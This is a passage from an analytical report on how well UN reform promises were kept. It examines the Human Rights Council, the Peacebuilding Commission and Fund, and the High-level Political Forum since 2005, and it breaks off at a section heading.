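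Any list of promises misses this kind of failure, because it includes only what negotiators agreed on. However, leaders did reaffirm nuclear disarmament in the 2024 Pact, and it isn't obvious that this achieved more than leaving it out in 2005.

### What separates the kept from the lapsed

| Promise | Formal step | Working body or process | Change by states | Change in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
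| Human Rights Council, Peacebuilding Commission | Yes, 2005–06 | Both meet; merits disputed | Disputed | Unclear |
| Emergency fund | Yes, 2005 | Yes | Donors pay, below target | Probably some lives saved |
| Democracy Fund | Taken before the summit | Yes, on a small scale | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| Human rights office budget | Yes | More money | Unclear | Unclear |
| Disability convention | Yes, 2006 | Yes | Most ratified; practice varies | Unclear |
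| Responsibility to protect | Yes | Partly; vetoes block action | Some national bodies | No visible improvement |
| Terrorism convention | No | Talks only | None | None |
| Review of old mandates | Begun, not completed | No | None | None |
| Aid of 0.7 per cent | None promised | Good statistics | A few donors | Missed; 0.26 per cent in 2025 |
| Security Council reform | No | Talks only | None | None |
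| Charter deletions | No | None | None | None |

Fourteen promises are clear enough to mark as kept or not. States kept eight: the two new bodies, the emergency fund, the human rights budget, the counter-terrorism strategy, the protocol on UN personnel, the disability convention and the Indigenous declaration. The six they did not keep are the terrorism convention, the mandate review, the aid target, Security Council reform and the two Charter deletions.

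Setting a date for a promise made no visible difference to whether states kept it. They kept four of the seven promises with a date and four of the seven without one.

Objections were decisive where the objector held a veto or controlled the money, but a great power's opposition was not always enough to block a promise. The United States voted against both the Human Rights Council and the Indigenous declaration, and the Assembly adopted them anyway. The Charter deletions, by contrast, lapsed even though no great power had objected in 2005.

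Whether the Assembly could take the promised step itself best separates the promises that were kept from those that were not. It could carry out nine of the fourteen alone and a tenth jointly with the Security Council, and it kept eight of these ten. The other four needed ratification or money from national governments, and states kept none of them.

The split is striking, but a single summit is limited evidence. The fourteen promises are a selection from a long document, and another reader might choose differently. Three of the four failures outside the Assembly's control needed a Charter amendment, so they are closer to one case than three. The measure also partly determines the result, since "kept" here mostly means that the Assembly passed something, which is within its power. And the summit may have contributed little even to the successes. Negotiators had been working on the disability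 convention since 2002 and on the Indigenous declaration since the 1980s, and both might have reached the Assembly at about the same time without the summit.

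## The Human Rights Council since 2006

Leaders promised a Human Rights Council in 2005 because many governments and campaigners had lost trust in its predecessor, the Commission on Human Rights. The General Assembly created the Council within six months, but this was worthwhile only if the Council did better than the Commission.

### Why the Commission lost credit

The Commission, created in 1946, drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and later appointed independent experts to report on particular abuses and countries. By 2005 it had 53 member states, elected by the 54 states of the UN's Economic and Social Council. Those 54 states rarely had much choice because regional groups usually proposed only as many candidates as they had seats, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The United Nations Human Rights Council*, a critique from a conservative American think tank.

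Governments with poor human rights records wanted seats on the Commission. Secretary-General Annan wrote in *Excerpt from Kofi Annan's Report on UN Reform* that states joined to shield themselves from criticism or to criticise others, and that this had left the Commission with a "credibility deficit". Kenneth Roth, then head of Human Rights Watch, compared it to "a jury that includes murderers and rapists", a remark that Chilton and Golan-Vilella (2016) took as the starting point for a study of its members, *Did the Creation of the United Nations Human Rights Council*. The Commission also met for only six weeks a year, in March and April, which often ruled out urgent action (Human Rights Watch, 2005).

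Annan proposed a smaller, standing council whose members would need two thirds of the Assembly's votes. Leaders at the summit agreed to create a council but left its mandate, size, membership and procedures to later talks led by the Assembly's president.

### What resolution 60/251 changed

After five months of talks, the UN General Assembly adopted *Human Rights Council* (2006), better known as resolution 60/251, by 170 votes to 4 with 3 abstentions.

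| | Commission, by 2005 | Council, since 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Economic and Social Council | General Assembly |
| Members | 53 | 47 |
| Election | By the Economic and Social Council, mostly from uncontested lists | By secret ballot, with a majority of all Assembly members |
| Re-election | No limit | At most two three-year terms in a row |
| Suspension of a member | Not possible | By two thirds of Assembly members voting |
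| Regular meetings | Six weeks a year | At least ten weeks, over three or more sessions |
| Emergency session | At the request of a majority of members | At the request of a third of members |
| Review of every state's record | None | Universal Periodic Review |

Negotiators dropped Annan's two-thirds rule for elections, so a candidate then needed 96 votes. The resolution asks states to consider a candidate's human rights record when they vote, but it sets no standard that would disqualify anyone.

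Cuba voted for the resolution but attacked its suspension clause. Its delegate pointed out in the UN General Assembly's *72nd plenary meeting* (2006) that abstentions don't count when calculating the two-thirds majority needed for suspension, so fewer states could suspend a member than were needed to elect it.

### How the Universal Periodic Review works

In the review, governments examine the record of every UN member in turn, including the most powerful. The Council set the rules in June 2007 in its founding package, the UN Human Rights Council's *United Nations Human Rights Council* (2007). A review has five steps:

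1. The government writes a report on itself. The UN's human rights office adds a digest of what UN bodies have found and a summary of submissions from campaigners and others.
2. The government answers questions in Geneva for three and a half hours. Any UN member may speak, usually for a minute or two, and most use the time to make recommendations.
3. The government says which recommendations it supports. It "notes" the others, which means it makes no commitment to carry them out.
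4. Some months later the full Council adopts the outcome, after hearing from the government, other states and campaign groups.
5. The government has until its next review, about four and a half years later, to act. That review is meant to concentrate on what it did about the recommendations it supported.

Governments don't have to accept the recommendations they receive. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, reports in *Key highlights* that Georgia had refused recommendations on torture allegations, political prisoners and restrictive laws by the time the Council adopted 13 outcomes in mid-2026.

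For years, participation was the review's best result. All 193 states took part in each of the first three rounds, although Israel missed its January 2013 date and attended that October instead. States faced no penalty for staying away, yet even hostile governments had come to take part, which is good evidence for the growth view.

The United States has now tested that norm by missing its review in November 2025 and again on 10 November 2026, which Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) called unprecedented. Washington said that taking part would imply support for the Council, according to CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism* (2026). Naharnet's *UN body agrees to postpone review of US rights record* (2026) reported that the Council responded by postponing the review until January. Its rules commit it to addressing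 "persistent non-cooperation" but don't specify how. The United States will probably stay away in January too. If other governments do the same in 2027 and 2028, it will show that full attendance depended on the great powers' example.

Whether states act on the advice is harder to establish. When the Council adopted the outcome of Rwanda's latest review in mid-2026, CIVICUS objected that the government had fallen short of its earlier commitments on civic freedoms. But even a high rate of follow-through would be weak evidence that the reviews caused it, because friendly governments can recommend what a state already plans to do, and the state can support the recommendation and carry it out. Downs and colleagues raised the same problem about treaties.

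### Who sits on the Council

The first election, in May 2006, went fairly well. Burma, North Korea, Sudan and Zimbabwe did not run, and Iran and Venezuela ran and lost, according to a critical account in the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The United Nations Human Rights Council*. Human Rights Watch (2006) called the new membership a substantial improvement. But China, Cuba, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia won seats.

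Chilton and Golan-Vilella provide the strongest statistical evidence for the Council's defenders on membership. They compared members with all other UN states from 1998 to 2013, covering eight years under the Commission and eight under the Council. Their index of repression runs from roughly −3 to 3, with higher scores meaning less repression. Commission members scored 0.57 points below other states on average and Council members 0.37 below, so the gap shrank by about a third. The remaining gap is not trivial, since about half a point separated Moldova from Greece in 2010.

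Critics prefer the ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that classes countries as free, partly free or not free. On that measure hardly anything changed:

- 24 of the last Commission's 53 members were free, or 45 per cent, according to figures from UN Watch, a Geneva group that often criticises the Council.
- 25 of the first Council's 47 members were free, or 53 per cent.
- Free states were a minority in every later year up to 2010, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Elections for U.N. Human Rights Council Underscore the Need for Reform*.
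- After the October 2018 election, 22 of 46 members were free, or 48 per cent, and the share rated not free was the highest since 2006, according to Freedom House figures that Human Rights Voices republished.

The two measures disagree partly because Freedom House rates political rights and civil liberties more broadly, while the index tracks repression. The reform also cut the mainly Western group from 10 of 53 seats to 7 of 47, while Asia went from 12 to 13. That alone would have lowered the share of free members, so the new election rules may have helped more than the raw count suggests. But a before-and-after comparison can't show that the rules caused the improvement.

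Competition seems to improve the Council's membership. Chilton and Golan-Vilella found that when regions offered a choice of candidates, the winners typically had better human rights records than the losers. Russia, for example, lost a contested race in 2023. The reform was designed to end the Commission's uncontested lists, but in 21 of the 35 regional elections from 2006 to 2012, the number of candidates equalled the number of seats.

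In October 2026, 15 candidates ran for 15 seats, the second year in a row with no contest in any region. *Uncontested vote lands 15 new States at the UN Human Rights Council* (2026), from the International Service for Human Rights, a Geneva group that supports rights defenders, counts six such elections: 2008, 2009, 2018, 2021, 2025 and 2026. Including 2008 and 2009 looks like a mistake, because Chilton and Golan-Villella list more candidates than seats in both years. They list no extra candidates in 2010, which the count omits. Burundi won a seat in 2026 despite what Human Rights Watch called "abusive human rights conditions" there, according to the Associated Press' *Human rights groups criticize uncontested election of 15 countries* (2026).

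### Suspensions, investigations and who escapes them

The Assembly has suspended Libya and Russia from the Council. It suspended Libya by consensus on 1 March 2011, less than a year after electing it, while Gaddafi's forces were attacking protesters. It restored Libya's rights that November, after his fall. On 7 April 2022 it suspended Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, by 93 votes to 24 with 58 abstentions. The 93 votes were 79 per cent of those cast but fewer than a candidate needs to win a seat, as Cuba had warned. The Commission could not have removed either state. Still, the Assembly has acted only against governments that were committing grave abuses and had few allies.

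The Council also reacts to emergencies more often than the Commission did. It has held more than 35 special sessions, compared with the Commission's five. It has set up investigations into Syria, North Korea, Myanmar, Ukraine and Sudan, among others. Its Myanmar mechanism, founded in 2018, collects and preserves evidence for trials and has passed material to prosecutors at the International Criminal Court. Human Rights Watch's *HRC@20* calls the mechanism a landmark. The United Nations' *Human Rights Council President Presents Report* summarises a debate in which Syria's delegate praised the Council's work on his country. He represented the government that replaced the one under investigation.

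These are gains over the Commission, although investigators can't make a government stop abuses. Eritrea has never admitted any of the Council's independent experts, according to CIVICUS, and has not addressed the findings of a 2016 inquiry.

Critics' main example of bias is the Council's treatment of Israel. The 2007 package made the Palestinian territories a permanent agenda item, while the Council discusses abuses everywhere else under general headings. Israel's delegate counted more than 100 resolutions condemning the country since 2006. Defenders can answer that the violations are grave and the occupation is long. Those facts justify scrutiny, but not a separate agenda item for one conflict.

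The Council has also failed to act on serious cases. In October 2021 it voted 21 to 18 against renewing its investigation of abuses in Yemen. A year later it rejected, by 19 votes to 17, even a debate on the UN rights office's report on Xinjiang, which had found possible crimes against humanity by China. In 2025 it was still silent on severe violations in China, Egypt and Yemen, according to CIVICUS Lens' *System under strain*.

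These votes support a modified power view. No state has a veto in the Council, so a powerful government needs allies there. China had enough allies in 2022, but Russia did not.

### Withdrawal and shortage of money

The United States stayed out of the Council until 2009, withdrew in 2018, returned in 2022 and withdrew again in 2025. President Trump's first administration accused the Council of bias against Israel. The Council continued its work after the withdrawals, but it lost a government that had pressed for competitive elections to its seats and opposed the separate agenda item on Israel.

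The cash shortage has done more immediate damage. The Council's mid-2025 session ended three days early, according to *FMR Bericht zur 59. Tagung des UN MRR* (2025) by Forum Menschenrechte, a network of German human rights groups. The UN's human rights chief gave the Council a list of tasks for that year that his office could not carry out for the time being. CIVICUS reported that by mid-2026 the office had halved its monitoring work and a hiring freeze had left investigations short of staff. The inquiry on the Democratic Republic of the Congo and a new mechanism for Afghanistan were the most affected. States had created the Afghan mechanism in 2025, after years of requests from campaigners, without ensuring that it could be staffed.

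### Two reviews of the Council's status

Resolution 60/251 required the Council to review its own work after five years and the Assembly to review the Council's status within the same period. The status review would consider whether the Council should remain a subsidiary body of the Assembly or become a principal organ of the UN, like the Security Council. Annan had left that choice to states in 2005, and the status review let them postpone it.

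The Assembly finished the first review on time, in June 2011. In resolution 65/281 it kept the Council as a subsidiary body and put off reconsidering that status for 10 to 15 years. The resolution passed by 154 votes to 4, with Canada, Israel, Palau and the United States voting against, according to the United Nations' *Five Years after Creation, General Assembly Maintains Human Rights Council* (2011).

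That review produced a funded office for the Council's president, a membership year starting in January and some clearer procedures. It did not address the main complaints. The United States had proposed that regional groups offer more candidates than seats, and that candidates face questions from civil society. According to the United States, other states dismissed the first idea out of hand and blocked the second. Israel failed to get the separate agenda item removed.

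The second review ended on 6 July 2026, about three weeks after its deadline, with resolution 80/287. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, left the Council's status unchanged and postponed further consideration of it to between 2036 and 2041, according to ISHR's *States miss opportunity to strengthen Human Rights Council at its 20th Anniversary*. ISHR had led more than 50 organisations in asking for a higher status, which they hoped would bring money, political weight and independence.

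Speeches in the United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript for that day show that there was little chance of strengthening the Council. The European Union and Uruguay still wanted it to become a principal organ but accepted that this was not achievable. China was satisfied with the Council's current status, and Iran objected even to mentioning its financing.

Because the Council is a subsidiary body of the Assembly, the Assembly's current review of old mandates also covers the Council's mandates, as ISHR reported. Making the Council a principal organ would require amending the Charter, which lists those organs, and an amendment needs the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council. The clause therefore required the Assembly to return twice to a question it could not settle alone.

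That explains the result on status but not the failure to fix elections, which the Assembly could have done by itself. Most states liked uncontested seats, or didn't mind them enough to object. A review clause guarantees a discussion, but if the discussion fails, the existing arrangement continues, so anyone who prefers it only has to wait. The clause gave reformers two chances to make their case and led to some useful repairs in 2011. On this evidence, the 2028 review of the Pact for the Future will probably take place roughly on schedule and leave the UN bodies involved much as they are.

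An expiry date works differently. Many of the Council's country mandates lapse unless members vote to renew them, which is how the Yemen investigation ended in 2021. The mandate of the expert on Eritrea survived an attempt to end it in 2025, according to the Universal Rights Group, a Geneva think tank, and the Council extended it for another year in 2026. If resolution 60/251 had made the whole Council expire in 2011, reformers could have demanded contested elections as a condition of renewing it. Governments that wanted to end country investigations could have set conditions too, and they might well have had more votes.

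## The Peacebuilding Commission since 2005

Leaders at the 2005 summit promised a Peacebuilding Commission because many countries that end a civil war soon go back to it. Peacekeepers arrive and donors pay for an election, but both leave while the army, courts and economy are still weak. When the UN founded the Commission, the Assembly's president, Jan Eliasson, told reporters that about half the conflicts of the previous 20 years had restarted within five years of a peace agreement, according to UN News' *UN establishes new body to prevent countries from sliding back into war* (2005). Researchers later disputed this figure, and some of their estimates were about half as high. Even a relapse rate of one in four would mean many renewed wars, and no UN body had the job of preventing them. The Security Council dealt with wars and peacekeeping missions, while the development agencies had their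 own programmes and budgets.

### A body that can only advise

On 20 December 2005 the UN General Assembly and Security Council adopted twin resolutions, *The Peacebuilding Commission* (resolution 60/180, 2005) and *Resolution 1645 (2005)* (2005). The Commission's main committee has 31 member states. Seven come from the Security Council and seven from the Economic and Social Council, and the Assembly elects seven more. The other ten are five large financial contributors and five large contributors of troops and police. For each country on its agenda, the Commission tries to bring together the government, donors and UN agencies, help raise money and propose a joint strategy.

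Nobody has to follow that strategy. The Commission decides by consensus, so any of its members can block a recommendation. Where the UN has a peacekeeping mission, the Commission's main purpose is to advise the Security Council "at its request". Under the founding rules, a government whose country was not on the Security Council's agenda could ask for advice only in "exceptional circumstances", when that country was on the verge of conflict.

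Brazil supported the Commission but disliked these limits. Its ambassador argued that the Commission should set its own agenda and not operate as a subsidiary of the Security Council, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, acting concurrently with General Assembly, establishes Peacebuilding Commission* (2005). Brazil and Argentina then abstained on a second resolution, 1646, which gave each of the five permanent members a seat on the main committee.

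The founding resolutions also asked the Secretary-General to set up a small Peacebuilding Support Office, within existing resources, and a Peacebuilding Fund that would rely on voluntary contributions. The Secretary-General controls the Fund, and the Commission cannot spend from it. People often call the three together the UN's "peacebuilding architecture", which makes it easy to credit the Commission with projects it did not choose.

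The founding text required a review after five years. It also required the Assembly and the Security Council to approve any resulting changes together, as they had approved the Commission itself. A permanent member can therefore veto any change to the Commission's powers. The Assembly can change the Human Rights Council's powers without the Security Council's approval.

### The reviews of 2010, 2015–16 and 2020

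The ambassadors of Ireland, Mexico and South Africa led the first review, in 2010. They found that the Commission had not fulfilled the hopes of 2005 and warned that it could settle into a minor role. The four countries on its agenda were Burundi, the Central African Republic, Guinea-Bissau and Sierra Leone. The ambassadors wanted the Security Council to ask the Commission for more advice, and they wanted that advice to be better.

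States responded with resolutions 65/7 and 1947, which changed little. The Assembly recognised that peacebuilding needed "adequate resources" and asked the Commission to describe its progress on the recommendations in its annual reports, according to a UN press release reprinted by Investidura. The reviews became regular because the resolutions also called for another one five years later, whereas the 2005 text had required only one review.

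The second review, in 2015, had more effect. A group of seven experts, led by the Guatemalan diplomat Gert Rosenthal, concluded that the UN treated peacebuilding as an afterthought, to be started once the fighting had stopped. They proposed the idea of "sustaining peace", which covers work before, during and after a conflict. In April 2016 the Assembly and the Security Council adopted the idea in resolutions 70/262 and 2282. This gave the Commission a reason to work with countries that had not recently been at war. In 2023 it dealt with ten countries and regions, some of them unaffected by conflict, according to a UN record of its meetings.

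The Security Council also said in 2016 that it intended to regularly request and draw on the Commission's advice, including when it set up, reviewed or closed peacekeeping missions, but this did not oblige it to do so. States also did not accept the experts' proposal that the Fund receive at least $100 million a year from assessed contributions.

In 2020, many states thought the 2016 text was still adequate and did not want to reopen sensitive subjects. The Global Observatory's *Key Takeaways from the 2025 Review of the UN Peacebuilding Architecture* (2025) calls the 2020 resolutions "essentially technical rollovers" of the 2016 text. They had five operative paragraphs (the numbered paragraphs that request or decide something).

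The Assembly's version did schedule a high-level meeting on how to pay for peacebuilding. That meeting took place in 2022, and in December 2023 the Assembly approved $50 million a year in assessed contributions for the Fund. This was half of what the experts had proposed in 2015, but it was the first time states had agreed to fund it jointly. A text with only five operative paragraphs thus helped produce the most important financial decision, so a text's length is a poor guide to its results.

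### What states agreed in 2025

The fourth review ended on 26 November 2025 with Assembly resolution 80/11 and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2805 (2025)*. The resolutions have 31 operative paragraphs, in which The Global Observatory counted at least 44 actions. States asked the Commission to publish a predictable yearly programme, follow up on its own recommendations, and help governments that want to write national strategies for preventing conflict. They also created an annual "peacebuilding week".

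The phrase "within existing resources" appears ten times. It applies to the peacebuilding week, meeting rooms, publicity, staff training and several of the new dialogues. The Support Office had lost staff to budget cuts that year, and in one paragraph states encourage each other to strengthen it, either within existing resources or with voluntary contributions.

Negotiators from Egypt and Slovenia put drafts under the silence procedure three times in November, and at least one government objected each time, according to Security Council Report's *Twin Resolutions on the 2025 Peacebuilding Architecture Review* (2025). The United States and China opposed citing the Pact for the Future, as early drafts did, although both had joined the consensus on the Pact 14 months earlier. They eventually accepted a reference to "relevant provisions adopted at the Summit of the Future". Argentina still dissociated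 itself from references to the Pact, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Proclaims 5 September as International Day of World's Indigenous Women* (2025).

This is a bad sign for the Pact, which was meant partly to give later negotiators agreed language to build on. In the first big peacebuilding negotiation after the summit, they could not even mention it by name. However, the 2025 resolutions do include support for national prevention strategies, which the Pact had called for.

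Negotiators also dropped a reference to the $50 million decision, along with language on climate change and the Sustainable Development Goals. They cut two provisions that some states saw as threats to the Security Council's authority, The Global Observatory reported. One draft provision had the Commission map the Council's agenda every year so that the two could consult early. The other said the Council should make specific requests when it wanted advice. The final text instead "encourages" more specific requests and early consultations, and repeats much of the 2016 language on peacekeeping missions.

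Norway's representative complained that states had failed to agree on concrete improvements to the Commission's working methods, and said that consensus should not become "a brake on joint ambitions". The United States joined the unanimous vote in the Security Council but warned against new mechanisms that could bypass the Council. It also said the Fund should rely mainly on voluntary contributions.

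Six weeks later the US president ordered the government to withdraw from both the Commission and the Fund. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, defines withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation and funding "to the extent permitted by law". The order came even though the United States had negotiated the text for most of a year, removed much of what it disliked and voted for the result.

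### The money

The Fund has spent more than $2 billion on over 1,150 projects in more than 75 countries and territories since it began, according to a UN News article republished by allAfrica (2026). That averages less than $2 million per project, so most are small.

Voluntary contributions to the Peacebuilding Fund fell from $170.8 million in 2022 to $132.3 million in 2025, about a quarter of the $500 million a year that Guterres wanted, according to the United Nations' *Peacebuilding Fund* (2026). The Fund approved $202.5 million of support in 2023, according to the United Nations' *Peacebuilding Fund* (2024), but $124 million in 2025.

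Assessed contributions, which began in 2025, were meant to make this income more reliable. Because states paid their UN dues late, the Fund had received only $6 million of the first $50 million by the end of that year. It had already approved $32.4 million of this money for ten projects in the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti and South Sudan.

Guterres's report warns that the shortage may leave the Fund less money for prevention, because countries in or just after a conflict will come first. That would partly undo the main achievement of the 2016 review, in which states widened the task from rebuilding after wars to preventing them as well.

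The American withdrawal should matter more for the Fund's assessed money than for its voluntary money. The United States is the largest contributor to the UN's regular budget, but it is not among the Fund's eleven largest donors since 2020. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden head that list on the United Nations' *Fund* page.

### Has it prevented any wars?

The Fund's reports contain many encouraging local results. In two regions of Guinea-Bissau, mediators helped farmers and herders agree on who could use land and water. Conflict incidents there fell from an average of 80 a month in 2018–2020 to 10 in all of 2024, according to Guterres's report. But the report also lists 106 herding conflicts resolved in 2025, so either disputes surged or the figures measure different things. On the border between Benin and Niger, reported violent incidents fell from 40 in July 2023 to 20 in January 2025.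 Herders move with the seasons, so comparing July with January is not very informative.

Ernstorfer (2026), in *Synthesis Review of UN Peacebuilding Fund (PBF) 2023-2024 Evaluations*, examined 79 project evaluations and found "compelling evidence" that projects had achieved meaningful results. The review is still quite critical, even though the Fund commissioned it from a consultant on its own roster. Many of the evaluations were weak, and some mostly listed activities. In three wider evaluations, which covered all of the Fund's work in Chad, El Salvador and The Gambia, evaluators struggled to determine what that work had achieved overall. In two of the three, they had to reconstruct afterwards what the projects were supposed to accomplish together. Ernstorfer recommends funding fewer, better-designed projects.

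Changes in whole countries are easier to observe, though their causes are harder to establish. Sierra Leone is usually cited as a success. It has not returned to civil war, and in 2007 the governing party lost an election and handed over power. According to the UN News article, the Fund contributed to peaceful elections there. The Commission and the Fund may have helped to keep the peace, but others had established it. The war had ended in 2002, four years before the Commission first met. Britain had sent troops in 2000, and the UN peacekeeping mission had about 17,000 soldiers at its peak.

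Burundi joined the agenda at the same time, in 2006, and the Fund gave it $35 million the following year. Some of this paid for barracks, so that soldiers would stop living among civilians. In 2015 President Pierre Nkurunziza sought a third term, and protests, a failed coup and killings followed. About 400,000 people eventually fled the country. When the crisis began, Burundi had been on the agenda for almost nine years, but the Commission could only talk to the government and brief the Security Council. It could not make either of them act.

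The other two countries on the agenda in 2010 did no better. Rebels overthrew the government of the Central African Republic in 2013, and a civil war followed. Guinea-Bissau's army seized power in 2012 and again on 26 November 2025, the day UN member states adopted the latest peacebuilding resolutions.

Three of the four countries had a coup or mass political violence while the Commission was paying attention to them. This does not show that the Commission failed, since it chose these countries because they were likely to relapse. Four countries are also too few for a statistical comparison with similar countries that were not on the agenda. The record does rule out the strongest claim for the Commission, that its sustained attention is enough to prevent a relapse.

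The Commission's own contribution is even harder to measure than the Fund's. Its founding text lists raising money as part of its first purpose, yet in 2025 states were still encouraging it to track how much it raised. It held its first formal strategic dialogue with the UN staff who run the Fund only in March 2025. Governments do seem to find the Commission useful for seeking support. Chad and São Tomé and Príncipe both presented national strategies to it in 2025, although this does not mean the Commission caused those strategies.

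### Why its scope grew and its authority did not

The Commission's chair now briefs the Security Council more often than before, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation (2025), a Swedish organisation that has worked closely with successive chairs. In its report that year on the Commission's evolution, the foundation still found the Commission's advice underused and its political leverage limited.

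The growth view explains part of this history well. In 2005 peacebuilding meant help for a few countries after a war. The Global Observatory's *UN Peacebuilding Week* (2026) reports that twenty years later, governments as different as those of Germany, Kenya and Syria described their own experiences of it at the first peacebuilding week. The regular reviews helped by giving states repeated chances to update a task that might otherwise have stayed as they wrote it in 2005. The reviews probably also helped keep the Commission in use, though the UN so rarely closes a body that the Commission might have survived anyway.

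The power view better explains what the reviews did not change. A wider scope barely constrains the permanent members, since governments take part voluntarily and the Commission only advises. A duty to consult it would restrict the Security Council, and each permanent member can veto such a change. Better drafting could not have removed that obstacle, but it could have done more about the lack of money and the weak evaluations, where the design view is stronger.

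States have called for the next review in 2030. It will probably give the Commission more tasks but leave the Security Council free to ignore the Commission's advice. Assessed contributions to the Fund will provide an earlier test. The Fund should have received $150 million in these contributions by the end of 2027, but on the present record it will probably have received less than half.

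## From the Commission on Sustainable Development to the High-level Political Forum

In 2013 the UN took the rare step of closing one of its bodies, the Commission on Sustainable Development, after twenty years of meetings. Leaders had decided to replace it at the 2012 UN conference in Rio de Janeiro, known as Rio+20, on sustainable development, which means meeting people's needs today without making it harder for later generations to meet theirs. The new body, the High-level Political Forum, is open to every state and attracts ministers and, every four years, heads of government, but it has little more power than the Commission had.

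### Why the Commission failed

Governments founded the Commission after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio to check that they kept the promises they made there. Early proposals were for a body as powerful as the Security Council, according to IISD's *Overseeing Agenda 2030*. Too few states agreed, and the Commission became a subsidiary of the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a much weaker UN organ. IISD's commentary argues that this virtually guaranteed failure, because ECOSOC was already supposed to be doing the same job.

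The Commission had some achievements in its first years, such as setting up a panel on forests in 1995 that led to a permanent UN forum on the subject. It invited ministers of finance and development as well as environment, but over time it became mainly a meeting of environment officials, who could not commit their governments on energy, farming or taxes. Biermann, Hickmann and Sénit (2022), in *Global Governance*, list two other weaknesses: a rigid agenda organised by sector, which kept out new problems, and a weak system for reviewing what states did. The sessions of 2007 and 2011 ended without agreement on policy.

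### Why Rio+20 produced a forum

Stakeholder Forum's *The Future of the High-level Political Forum* (2020) records one alternative, a Sustainable Development Council under the General Assembly. A panel appointed by Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon recommended such a council in January 2012. It would have met throughout the year, and states would have reviewed one another. Leaders at Rio chose a forum instead and left its format to later talks, as world leaders had done with the Human Rights Council in 2005. The Rio agreement also left out a proposal for a UN representative for future generations. The Assembly founded the Forum in July 2013.

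According to IISD's commentary, a stronger body was unrealistic because diplomats in New York would not accept one outside or above ECOSOC, and because amending the UN Charter was not feasible. But the Charter was only part of the obstacle, because the Assembly could have created this council by ordinary resolution, as it had the Human Rights Council, and too many states did not want it. As a compromise, the Forum meets under ECOSOC every year and also under the Assembly every four years.

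The promise made at Rio+20 to create the Forum counts as kept, since the Forum first met fifteen months later. But a tally of kept promises doesn't show that leaders had already reduced this one to something the General Assembly could easily do by itself.

### How the Forum works

In 2015 states adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals to succeed the Millennium Development Goals. The new goals have 169 targets, most of them due by 2030. States gave the Forum the central role in reviewing progress. It meets every July for a week or more, including three days for ministers. It examines about five of the goals in depth, hears reports from governments and adopts a ministerial declaration. Every four years, in September, leaders meet for two days at the SDG Summit. Summits took place in 2019 and 2023, and the next is in 2027.

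Governments' reports are called voluntary national reviews. A government decides when to report, assesses its own progress and presents the result in New York. It has fifteen minutes to speak, followed by fifteen minutes of discussion, according to Beisheim's *Conflicts in UN Reform Negotiations* (2021). The Secretary-General has issued reporting guidelines, but states agreed in 2016 that these were only a "suggested tool".

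The Forum's review is much gentler than the Human Rights Council's Universal Periodic Review, and the Forum does not collect recommendations. Some experts wanted to link the two reviews, but governments could not agree.

The Forum has no money of its own and cannot give orders to governments or UN agencies. Its secretariat is the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which has many other tasks. In *High Level Political Forum on Sustainable Development*, Abbott and Bernstein (2015) concluded that the Forum would have to rely on "orchestration", which means getting other organisations to do the work by bringing them together, supporting them and suggesting a direction. They thought the Forum's design showed that states had intended it to work this way.

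### What it delivered

Beisheim and Fritzsche (2022), in *The UN High-Level Political Forum on Sustainable Development*, tested that idea on the Forum's first full cycle, from 2016 to 2019. They focused on its review of the goal on peace, justice and strong institutions, which they chose as a hard case because it is one of the most contested goals. The secretariat had to set up a new process with ten international organisations for that review. Beisheim and Fritzsche found that the secretariat did orchestrate, by convening others and influencing what they did, but that political conflict and a lack of resources limited the results.

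The ministerial declaration illustrates those limits. Governments negotiate it before the meeting, so it can't reflect anything they learn there. Since 2018 they have repeatedly had to vote on parts of it, and in 2020 they adopted no declaration because the meeting was online and they would not vote that way. In 2025 the United States demanded a vote on the whole text, which passed by 154 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel voting against (Irfan, 2025, *UN Forum Affirms Stronger Commitment To Achieve Sustainable Development*).

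In July 2026 governments voted to delete a reference to the transition away from fossil fuels, which they had all accepted at the 2023 climate conference in Dubai. The developing countries' group argued that the Forum should not single out particular climate agreements, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–15 July 2026* (2026). Earlier consensus did not guarantee that negotiators could cite the text, as was also the case with the Pact for the Future in the peacebuilding talks.

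Voluntary promises by others have fared worse. When Biermann and colleagues examined the UN's online register, governments, companies and campaigners had listed over 5,000 partnerships and commitments on it. The register held 174 progress reports, while another 1,052 were late and 3,556 were more than two years overdue. Some of those partnerships may be working well without filing reports, but the register doesn't show whether they are.

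### The largest study of the goals' effects

That chapter is part of a wider assessment by 61 scholars of the political effects of the Sustainable Development Goals. The assessment covers more than 3,000 studies published between 2016 and April 2021. The scholars searched a database of academic journals by keyword, discarded irrelevant studies based on their titles and abstracts, and read the rest in depth. For the chapter on global governance, the search found 470 publications, of which 90 looked relevant. The team added others from different sources and read 142 in total. The figure of 3,000 therefore overstates the amount of direct evidence, which still runs to hundreds of studies.

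The scholars looked for three kinds of effect:

- Discursive: governments and organisations talk differently, for example by citing the goals in their plans.
- Normative: they change laws, regulations or policies because of the goals.
- Institutional: they create departments, committees or programmes for the goals, or reorganise existing ones.

Researchers found that the Sustainable Development Goals had mostly changed how people talked about sustainable development, with only a few examples of other effects. They found little evidence that governments had moved substantial money to the goals. Governments tended to pursue the goals that matched what they already wanted to do, and new institutions often followed existing priorities. Paraguay's development plan for 2030, for instance, dates from 2014, a year before the goals were adopted, and the government never merged the two.

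The scholars concluded that the Forum had become a useful meeting place but had failed to provide political leadership or to make UN bodies work together coherently. They attributed these failures to a broad and unclear mandate, a lack of resources and conflicting national interests.

Many of the underlying studies assumed that the goals had caused any change after 2015 that matched them. This would tend to exaggerate the goals' effects, which makes it more striking that the assessment found so few. But the assessment could also have missed effects, because the scholars relied mainly on work in English, had little information on local government or the poorest countries, and stopped less than six years after states adopted the goals. On this evidence, the talk view was largely right about the first five years, but the assessment can't show whether the talk would later lead to action.

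### Why reviews have not made the Forum stronger

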